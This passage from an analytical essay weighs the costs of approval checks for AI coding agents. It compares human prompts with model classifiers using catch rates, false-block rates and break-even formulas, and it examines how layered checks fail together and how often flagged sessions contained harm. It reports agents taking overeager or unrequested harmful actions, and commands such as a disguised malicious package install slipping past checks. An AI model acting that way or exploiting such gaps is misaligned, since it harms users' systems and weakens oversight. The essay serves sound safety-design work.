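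That result follows from a fatigue curve that was assumed, not observed in real reviewers. The simulated reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. In a separate simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that changing the assumptions about fatigue could change which approval policy performed best. A policy that keeps the wrong prompts can therefore reduce friction without improving safety.

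Another option is to narrow lasting approvals. Conleash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets users limit an approval to things such as particular folders or recipients. In the study's nine tasks, users chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with Conleash as with ordinary prompts. The result is promising but early, since the study had only 16 participants. It suggests that some users choose "Always Allow" because the prompt has no convenient narrower option.

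### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation can help decide which actions to check. If an action has a probability *p* of causing harm, and that harm would mean a loss of *L*, the expected loss without a check is *p·L*.

A check costs *c* each time and catches a share *d* of dangerous actions. It also stops a share *f* of harmless ones, each at a cost of *b*. With the check, the expected cost is

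*c* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f·b*

The terms are the cost of checking, the remaining harm and the cost of false blocks. The check pays if this total is less than *p·L*, which simplifies to

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·b*

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. The table uses assumed costs of $0.25 for a human prompt (about eight seconds of a developer's time at $112 an hour), $0.01 for a model check and $0.50 for a false block. For simplicity, it leaves out false blocks by people and treats harmful actions as rare, so 1 − *p* is close to 1.

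| Check and source of its rates | *d* | *c* | *f·b* | Break-even expected loss, *p·L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, Anthropic's tester study | 13.6% | $0.25 | – | $1.84 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts, same study | 5% | $0.25 | – | $5.00 |
| Person, Yan's experiment | 59.6% | $0.25 | – | $0.42 |
| Model, Anthropic's tests | 89% | $0.01 | $0.002 | $0.0135 |
| Model, ambiguous requests in AmPermBench | 29.7% | $0.01 | $0.16 | $0.57 |

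For an action that could cause $10,000 of damage, prompting one of Anthropic's testers would be worth the cost if the chance of harm was above about 1 in 5,400. A model check with Anthropic's rates would be worth the cost if the chance was above about 1 in 740,000. On these assumptions, a model can reasonably check almost every shell command, but a person should be asked to approve only those with a noticeable risk.

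These figures are illustrative because the dollar amounts are assumptions and the rates come from tests with different tasks and participants. Even within the fourth row, the catch rate comes from planted commands, while the 0.4% false-block rate comes from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The catch rate hardly affects that row's break-even loss, which rises only from $0.0135 to $0.0145 with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic found for real overeager actions.

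At the 31.9% false-block rate that Ji and colleagues measured on the actions the classifier judged, false blocks account for about 94% of the cost of checking. This is why the break-even loss in the last row is 42 times as high as in the row above. A false block may require only a single retry, but it can waste hours of work if it stops an unattended job.

The calculation also supports careful human review of high-stakes changes. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing a database change, at a cost of about $19, and would catch 90% of dangerous mistakes. If a mistake would cost $100,000, the review is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 4,800. The 90% is hypothetical, but even if the engineer caught only half of the mistakes, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,700.

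The formula treats each action as separate, but prompts affect one another. An extra prompt on a harmless command costs more than $0.25 if it makes the user less careful with the next dangerous command. The catch rate should also give more weight to mistakes that do more damage. A check that prevents the loss of nine scratch files but misses the loss of one database has a 90% catch rate, even though it prevents almost none of the damage.

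Mistakes can also lead to other mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this in a model of how much of an agent's work a person should review. Let *a* be the share of actions without review, *c*ᵣ the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one. A further number, β, represents how strongly errors spread as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action can be written as

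(1 − *a*)·*c*ᵣ + *a·h*·(1 + β*a*)

If *h* is less than *c*ᵣ and errors spread, the cost is lowest at

*a*\* = (*c*ᵣ − *h*) / (2β*h*)

as long as this value lies between 0 and 1. In one example, the expected harm is a third of the cost of review, and the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. Looking at a single action would suggest reviewing none of them, since each review costs three times what it saves. The model still recommends reviewing about a fifth because errors in unreviewed work can build on each other. It is a conceptual model with no measured value for β, and it implicitly assumes that a reviewed action never causes harm. Anthropic's testers were nowhere near that reliable.

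### Mistakes that two checks share

If two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second should catch the same share of what the first misses as it catches overall. At that rate, Anthropic's testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 planted commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 (5%), compared with nearly 15% of the commands that it blocked.

The classifier and the testers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been about 90.5%. This gap is small only because the testers caught so few commands.

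A likely explanation is that some commands look less dangerous than others to both people and models. The difference between 5% and 15% would be unlikely to arise by chance if every tester had seen a different command. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted, and the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few.

Because of this overlap, adding the testers' refusals to the model check caught only 6 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 0.57%. At $0.25 per prompt, the extra prompt is worth its cost only if the expected loss before either check exceeds about $44, compared with $1.84 for a prompt used alone. Sending routine commands to a person after the classifier has approved them is therefore poor value, unless the person reviews them much more carefully than the testers did.

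A second layer adds more protection if it doesn't depend on recognizing danger. A sandbox without network access stops an upload even if the command looked harmless to the model and the user. Willison gives the example of a project that presents installing a malicious package as a normal step before running its tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably protect against this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

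Different kinds of layers can still fail together if one setting controls both, as a broad allow rule does for the prompt and the sandbox in Codex. To find such connections, a team could run the same dangerous test cases against each control alone and against all of them together, then count the cases that get past the full combination. Multiplying the separate miss rates would underestimate the combined miss rate if the controls tend to miss the same cases.

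### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted commands can't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, but Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions comes closer to doing so. Unrequested harm with a severity of at least 7 appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had less unrequested harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

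The flagged sessions may not represent the rest. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions overall. The session counts are invented, but without the real flagging rates, nobody outside Anthropic can rule out such a reversal.

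Users also choose manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. A severity of 7 represents harm at the production level, so sessions like his have more opportunity to reach it, however carefully he reviews them. This could make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length could bias the comparison against auto mode, because auto mode sessions run longer between interruptions, which gives the agent more chances to do harm.

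A model also graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The second judgment resembles the one Anthropic's classifier most often gets wrong. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would record some of the harm the classifier allowed as requested by the user, and auto mode would look safer than it was. It could also have treated a user's reflexive click as a request, which would make manual approval look safer. Anthropic reports no comparison between these grades and human ones.

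The figures are still useful because they come from real work and the difference is large. They are modest evidence that auto mode did no worse than typical manual review among the sessions that came to Anthropic's attention, but they don't show that the mode caused the difference. Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show causation either, because more productive developers may have adopted the mode sooner.

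A better test would randomly assign new users to one of the two modes, record all serious harm, and have human graders judge a sample without knowing which mode produced it. Anthropic could also run a less exact test using the staggered change of default in 2026, by comparing the change in harm among customers who got the new default in August with the change among those who kept Manual for longer.

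### Matching controls to actions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering five things when deciding whether to interrupt an agent: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether it is new in that setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends matching oversight to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

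The agent's confidence is the weakest of these guides, since an agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for the user's own may still be confident. Reversibility is more dependable and needn't cause many interruptions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible. If that share held for a coding agent, requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would produce 80 prompts per 10,000 actions. Some would be for actions as minor as sending a routine email, so the size of the possible loss should count too.

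Teams already make some of these distinctions. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions. Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen, a platform engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The table extends this approach to common kinds of action. No study described here has tested these combinations, so a team should try them on its own work first.

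| Action | Main control | Additional protection | When a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the project's source files | Let it run without a prompt | Version control and checkpoints | When reviewing the finished change |
| Run tests, builds or scripts | Sandbox with no network access | Snapshot of files that Git doesn't track | If the command needs broad access outside the sandbox |
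| Install libraries | Sandbox with a domain allowlist | Model-based approver for new sites | If the source is unfamiliar |
| Use a password or access key | Deny reads of credential files | Proxy that adds a narrow credential to permitted requests | Before the agent gets any new credential |
| Delete files that Git doesn't track | Snapshot or staged changes | Model-based approver | If no other copy exists |
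| Push to the agent's own branch | Narrow allow rule | Branch protection on the Git server | During normal code review |
| Delete or overwrite shared branches | Branch protection on the Git server | Ask rule and a dry run | Every time, with the affected branches listed |
| Change a production system | Narrow, short-lived credential, read-only where possible | Dry run, backup and delayed deletion | Every time, with time set aside for the review |
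| Send a message, make a payment or publish something | Ask rule for that tool | Limits on recipients and amounts | Every time, with the recipient and the content or amount shown |
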